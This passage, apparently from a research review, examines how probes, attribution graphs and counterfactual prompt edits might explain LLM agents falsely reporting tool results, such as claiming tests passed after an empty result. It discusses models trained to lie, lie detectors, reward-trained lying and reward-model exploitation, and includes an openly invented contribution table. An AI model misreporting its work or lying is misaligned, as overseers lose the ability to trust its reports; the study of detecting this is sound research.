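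Training explains only part of the drop. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead of fine-tuning to produce the same secret about gender, the "did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85, but the other two detectors did badly. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have weakened the probe, while the other two failed on this kind of lie even without it. A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the team had selected for beliefs that appear in that reasoning.

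None of the 13 models was trained to misreport a tool call. A model trained to do so could be used to check whether a method can find a known cause of false reports. It would need a control like those of Kane and colleagues, who paired each deceptive model with one trained on the same user prompts but always with honest responses. A circuit found this way would then need testing in a model that invents results without being trained to.

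### When the truth and the prescribed answer coincide

Even with reliable labels, a probe may learn something other than what its name suggests. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, September 2026) demonstrated this with a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival.

| Secret bit | Who asks | True answer | Prescribed answer |
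|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ally | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Ally | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Rival | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Rival | 1 | 0 |

In the ally rows, the true and prescribed answers are identical. A probe trained only on those rows gets the same labels whether the researcher calls it a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe, and nothing in the data can show which it learned. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". In the rival rows the labels are opposites, so the same probe's scores must satisfy

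AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by rewarding it for playing the game well, until it lied to the rival every time. The model's final layer still carried information about the truth during rival conversations. A probe trained on both ally and rival conversations detected it there with an AUROC of 1.000. A probe trained only on ally conversations scored 0.006 on the same activity, from which a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth.

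The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The prompt stated the secret bit, so the probe may have read a retained copy of it. When Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers.

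Training a new probe for each prompt can be misleading too. On one prompt given to Llama 3.1 8B, a newly trained probe and an existing one both classified unseen ally conversations perfectly. On the same set of rival conversations, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the existing one had an AUROC of 0.986. Researchers who compare versions of an agent's task should therefore also apply one unchanged probe to all of them.

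### The same ambiguity in an agent's logs

In ordinary agent logs, the agent mostly reports success when a tool worked and an error when it failed, so "the tool succeeded" and "report success" are nearly the same label. Suppose a test run returns an empty result, and a probe trained on these logs signals success just before the agent falsely reports that its tests passed. The agent may have mistaken the empty result for a success, or the probe may only be detecting what the agent is about to write.

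The crossed design separates some of these labels, as the honest reports show.

| Posted result | Result is usable | Honest report gives a verdict | Honest report says the tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some failed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Empty, status ok | No | No | No |
| Explicit error | No | No | No |

When tests fail, an honest agent has a usable result but does not report success, so these cases distinguish the two. But the two middle columns are still identical, so a probe trained on these honest reports could confuse having a usable result with being about to give a verdict.

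One remedy is to add requests that don't call for a verdict. After the same four posts, the developer could ask which folder contains the test files. The agent then has no reason to say whether the tests passed, but the result may still be usable or unusable. Researchers could train one probe on both kinds of request and apply it unchanged to the false reports about empty results. If the probe indicated that the result was unusable, that information would have been available when the agent wrote "passed".

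A probe's success at reading the truth from the agent's activations would not show that the agent used the information. In the reward-trained Gemma model, the probe trained on both kinds of conversation read the truth perfectly. Jayabahu steered the model along that probe's direction, but this made at most 2 of 1,000 false answers truthful at the layers and strengths tested.

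## What an attribution graph of an agent's report would have to show

An attribution graph traces how the model's internal features influence its output, so it is less likely than a probe to pick out information that the model does not use. But researchers have mostly computed these graphs for very short prompts, and an agent writes its report after a long series of tool calls and results.

### Limits that matter more for agents

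The graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts. The share may well be lower for agents' reports, partly because of error nodes, which mark what the transcoder missed. Ameisen and colleagues describe how Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software written in scrambled capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace the refusal back to those words. They suspect the transcoder did badly because the prompt was unusual. Tool results are often unusual text too, full of file paths, codes and truncated data.

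Attribution graphs, including those made with the open-source program *circuit-tracer*, also omit inactive features. If "status: ok" suppressed the features that would have led the agent to report missing data, those features would not appear in the graph of the false report. Researchers could look for them by comparing prompts, as with Jordan and Batkin, but would have to guess which version of the prompt activates them. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more open-ended search, in which researchers would switch off active features and see which inactive ones become active.

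Each attribution graph covers a single output token, so the report "I ran the tests and all 14 passed" needs at least three graphs, one each for "ran", "14" and "passed". *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) partly addresses this limitation by tracing selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and combining the results into one graph per sentence.

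The length of an agent's context is another obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues report roughly a hundred active features at each token position. At that rate, the customer-service prompts on which Gong and colleagues tested the tool-call vector would each contain between 540,000 and 1.6 million active features. According to *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026), the computation needed to build a graph grows in proportion to the length of the text, so a 10,000-token transcript would need 200 times as much as a 50-token prompt. Even short prompts can be slow to process. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 20 minutes on one H100, a data-centre processor, for a simple question about an image.

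Researchers could shorten the transcript to the request, the last tool call and its result before tracing it. If the agent still makes the false claim, they can trace the short version. If it doesn't, the claim may depend on the deleted text, and they would have to trace the full transcript.

Even a readable graph leaves out much of the computation. For the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, Birardi and Paulo compare their automated grouping of the graph's features with a manual one. The manual grouping covered 21 features, which carried 30% of the influence from the prompt to the output. The automated grouping covered 458 of 1,182 features and carried 53%.

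The replacement model may also reach the same output as the original model by a different route. Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes to both models and compared the effects. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew over later layers. A path from a tool result to a report may cross many layers, and the graph's predictions are weakest for such paths.

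### Whether the model read the result

Fixed attention patterns are the most serious limit of attribution graphs for agents. Suppose the graph for "passed" has a strong edge from "status: ok" and none from the empty body. It may be that no attention head attended to the body, or that one did but the information it moved had no effect. The empty body might also have changed where the heads attended, an influence the graph leaves out because it treats attention patterns as fixed.

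Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that word. The team found that this gap made their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

Kamath and colleagues addressed the gap in July 2025. Before a head divides its attention among positions, it computes a score for each pair of positions, one doing the reading (q) and one being read (k). If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, the score splits into pairs of features:

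score(q, k) = Σ aᵢ·aⱼ·(fᵢ · W_QK · fⱼ) + terms for bias and error

Here aᵢ and fᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at q, aⱼ and fⱼ are those of a feature at k, and W_QK is the head's learned matrix. A large positive term means that the pair of features draws the head's attention to k. The team also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph, so a researcher can trace an edge to the heads responsible and then to the features that directed their attention.

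One test case was a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The older graph showed only that Haiku answered "B" because "B" was in the prompt. The new method found attention heads that attend to features marking an answer as correct, especially when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. How the model computed those features remained unclear because error nodes hid the inputs.

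Another of their examples is closer to checking a report. When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, it used "concordance heads", which attend when two things fit together. When asked whether a banana is red, it used "discordance heads", which attend when the two clash. The team found no clear sign that the model first worked out the colour and then compared it with the question. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the input to these heads changed "Yes" to "No". Changing "No" to "Yes" took stronger steering, possibly because the model accepts a statement only if several checks succeed but rejects it after a single clash.

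If an agent checks "passed" against its tool result in this way, an empty result may be hard to catch because, unlike a list of failed tests, it contains nothing that contradicts the word. This is a conjecture, since Kamath and colleagues did not study tool results.

The method has limitations. It builds the graph from sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so effects that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question. The attention a position receives also depends on the scores of other positions, and a high score for "status: ok" doesn't explain why the empty body scored lower. Scores are available for every position, but a person has to find the important ones.

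In 2026, researchers were still trying to explain why a model attends to a particular token. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, write that the field lacks tools for this and offer a way to split attention scores into a few readable components. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces a method that identifies the signals behind a head's attention from a single run of the model, without a replacement model or patching.

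These advances are not yet standard. The graphs in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026) still treat attention as constant. So do the graphs in *DifFRACT* (2026), which studies an image generator and calls explaining attention a "separate, harder problem". *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains models to have sparser attention, but its graphs also hold the attention patterns fixed.

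Some newer graphs cover subjects closer to agents' reports. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studies models that answer from retrieved documents and traces how information moves between token positions, without dividing it into features. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how a concept injected into a model leads the model to report that it has detected something. A similar study of an agent could replace the injected concept with the difference between a full and an empty test result. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) is a case study of agents that hallucinate elements of web pages, an error about the agent's surroundings rather than its own work.

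### Testing explanations by experiment

An explanation of a false report should predict which changes would make the report honest. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) applied this standard to three interpretability tools. Its automated pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), samples a model's replies to real prompts and looks for unexpected behaviour. An investigating agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

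In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short function called randomNum. It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the original names apparently caused most of the errors.

In another case, which is close to an invented action, a model made up a file name for a tool call because its system prompt told it to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. Comparing the model's responses with and without the rule revealed the cause without any information about its internal activity.

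To test the tools, the researchers gave a predictor model a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They kept only clear cases, in which the true change was at least 50 points or at most 15. Some predictors were also allowed up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B.

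| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool worked better than reading the transcript, and two clearly worsened Gemini's performance. The result was the same when the team studied Qwen3-8B, allowed more tool calls, or had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions.

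The predictors did use the tools' output. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus 4.8 changed its answer on 16% of the claims where the edit affected the behaviour and 10% of those where it didn't, mostly towards predicting no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the first group and rose from 74% to 81% on the second. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that the edited part caused the behaviour for only 3 of the 479 claims where it did.

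In one failure, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma made a tool call for the goals of a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. This led the predictor to the wrong answer, that changing the default would make no difference. It had leaned towards the right answer when given only the transcript.

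The researchers also questioned how much these tools help in finding possible causes. They described a misreported tool result, similar to the case of the tool that returned 492, to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 and asked for five possible causes. In all ten attempts, both models listed the published cause first, which was that the misreporting model had worked out the answer itself and relied on that over the tool's result. It is harder to establish which of several plausible causes is correct.

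In a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only "suggestive evidence" for now. They note that Anthropic uses such tools in its system cards, usually without checking how much a reader could have learned from the transcript. They still consider the tools valuable because system cards often concern more sophisticated behaviour, or beliefs that no prompt edit can isolate. In a comment under the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers calls the test fair but says interpretability has most to offer in other settings.

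The test did not include attribution graphs. Karvonen and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation for the result, that causal claims might require access to a model's weights or circuits, which graphs provide. They also excluded steering and patching, because an intervention comes close to running the experiment that the predictor is supposed to predict. A study of an agent's report has no reason to exclude these methods.

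### Seven criteria

A convincing circuit explanation of an agent's false report would need to meet the following criteria.

1. The graph explains a token at which the report commits to a claim, such as "passed" after "The tests".

2. The graph traces a path from the tool result to that token, or the researchers demonstrate that there is none. The path may be indirect, because models often store information on line breaks and punctuation. A missing edge doesn't demonstrate absence, since pruning or an error node may have hidden it. Researchers would have to patch in activity from a different result and show that the report stays the same. Backup paths complicate even this test. When Kamath and colleagues stopped some heads from attending to a word, later heads seemed to compensate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats such arrangements as OR gates, in which either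 path is enough.

3. The supposed default is active across reports, whatever the outcome. For a success default, the same push towards "passed" should appear after passed tests, failed tests, empty results and errors. Lindsey and colleagues found something comparable in a version of Haiku that had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, which score replies during training. Features for those biases were active in every conversation between a human and an assistant, and received input directly from features for that format. Under the misfire account, the default to look for is a push towards reporting missing data.

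4. Something suppresses the default, and it responds to evidence. A feature that fires on the word "error" is not enough. It should also respond to a list of failed tests that never uses the word, and ignore an error message about something else. If a misfire is responsible, the suppressor should respond to a cue that normally accompanies a usable result, such as a success status.

5. Interventions change the report in both directions at close to natural strength. Strengthening the suppressor should make a false report honest, and weakening it should make an honest report false. The tool-call vector met this standard on coding prompts, but the steering of Haiku did not. Birardi and Paulo's default was to amplify features by a factor of 20, which would also be too strong.

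6. The mechanism transfers to other tools and other wording. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The push towards "passed" might likewise involve different features from the push towards "done" or "fixed". Attention heads may vary too. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, introducing a tool called HeadVis, warns that heads can behave differently on specific datasets than on text in general.

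7. The explanation predicts new cases. Researchers should write down which edits and interventions will change the report before trying them, and compare their accuracy with that of someone who has read only the transcript.

The published graph of the 492 episode meets the first two criteria but, without interventions, not the fifth.

### The criteria applied to a test report

The test-run design with matched histories provides the versions to compare and the logit margin to explain. The margin is positive when the model favours "passed" over the best honest alternative. If the tests did pass, "passed" is also honest, but it is still compared with the same alternatives as in the other versions. The contributions below are invented, and each row sums the paths that begin at one source in the context.

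| Source of the contribution | All passed | Empty, status ok | Explicit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a report | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| "status: ok" | +0.8 | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| Rest of the posted result | +3.0 | −1.2 | −4.0 |
| Goal stated earlier ("get the tests passing") | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Error nodes | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Margin | +5.8 | +1.3 | −2.1 |

When the result is empty, the margin of +1.3 makes "passed" about 3.7 times as likely as the best honest alternative. The request contributes +1.5 in all three versions, as a default toward reporting success would. Without that contribution, the margin would fall to −0.2 and the honest wording would become more likely than "passed". Without the status line's direct contribution, the margin would still favor "passed", at +0.4.

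The evidence of failure also moves the margin in the right direction. If researchers strengthened the contribution of the empty result from −1.2 to −4.0, the level it reaches after an error, the margin would be −1.5. If they weakened the contribution of the error to −1.2, the margin would be +0.7 and the agent would probably claim success. Both changes stay within the range the model reaches without intervention, so they would satisfy the fifth criterion if they worked in the original model. These margins are only the graph's predictions, calculated by subtraction, and a real intervention can also change attention and activate other features.

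The numbers don't show why the empty result contributes so little. Suppose the error and the empty body would each contribute −12 if a head gave it full attention. If the head gave a third of its attention to the error and a tenth to the empty body, they would contribute −4.0 and −1.2, and the difference would come entirely from attention. Alternatively, the head might attend equally to both, and the empty body might carry a weaker signal. An ordinary attribution graph would show −1.2 in either case, but the head contributions and attention scores that Kamath and colleagues calculate could distinguish the two.

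A third possibility, which would favour the misfire account, is that "status: ok" suppressed features that would otherwise have signalled the missing data. Those features would be inactive and therefore absent from the graph, so the +0.9 for the status line would understate its influence. To test this, researchers would need to remove the status line and trace the report again. If the contribution of the empty body then went from −1.2 to, say, −3.5, the status line had been suppressing it.

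The error nodes matter less here because their contribution of −0.3 is too small to account for the positive margin. If they had contributed +2.0, the false report might have depended on something we could not identify from the graph.

### What the four explanations predict

The table compares possible explanations for a false report about an empty result. The prediction about coverage applies when the developer has asked for a certain level of test coverage and the coverage tool returns nothing.

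| | Misfiring evidence signal | Success default | Backward construction | Knowing misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of the push towards success | "status: ok" or a filled field | The end of the task or the request for a report | The desired outcome, in the request or the agent's plan | An aim that a false report would serve |
| Signal that the result is missing, before the claim | Suppressed by the misleading cue | Absent, or present but too weak | Absent, or present but not used | Present, and used in deciding what to write |
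| Remove the success status | Fewer false reports | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Strengthen the signal that the result is missing | Fewer false reports | Fewer false reports | Fewer, if it changes the verdict before the model adds details | Little change |
| Raise the coverage target from 80% to 90% | Invented figure stays about the same | Invented figure stays about the same | Invented figure rises | Invented figure may rise, to seem convincing |
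| Make honesty serve the agent's aim better | Little change | Little change | Little change | Fewer false reports |

No single row is decisive. If false reports drop when researchers remove the success status, that favours a misfire over a default, but the agent might also have taken its verdict from the status and worked backwards to the details. Researchers could test for that combination by removing the status and raising the target, separately and together. If the status supplies the verdict and the target supplies the figure, removing the status should reduce false claims, and raising the target should change the figure in the remaining ones.

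Evidence that a misreport was knowing has to come from before the false claim. The graph would have to show that features representing the missing result contributed to the choice of a false wording. If those features were active but contributed only towards an honest report, then the model represented the truth but other influences outweighed it, which fits a default better than a knowing misreport.

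Some graphs may match none of the columns, for instance if the agent copied the number 14 from an earlier test run in the same transcript. Changing the earlier number to 17 would test this, because if the agent is copying, the false report should then mention 17 tests.

Several of these tests, including the changes to the status line, the target and the earlier number, only require editing the prompt. Researchers can therefore run them first, on any model, and use tracing, which is slower, only for the explanations these tests don't rule out.
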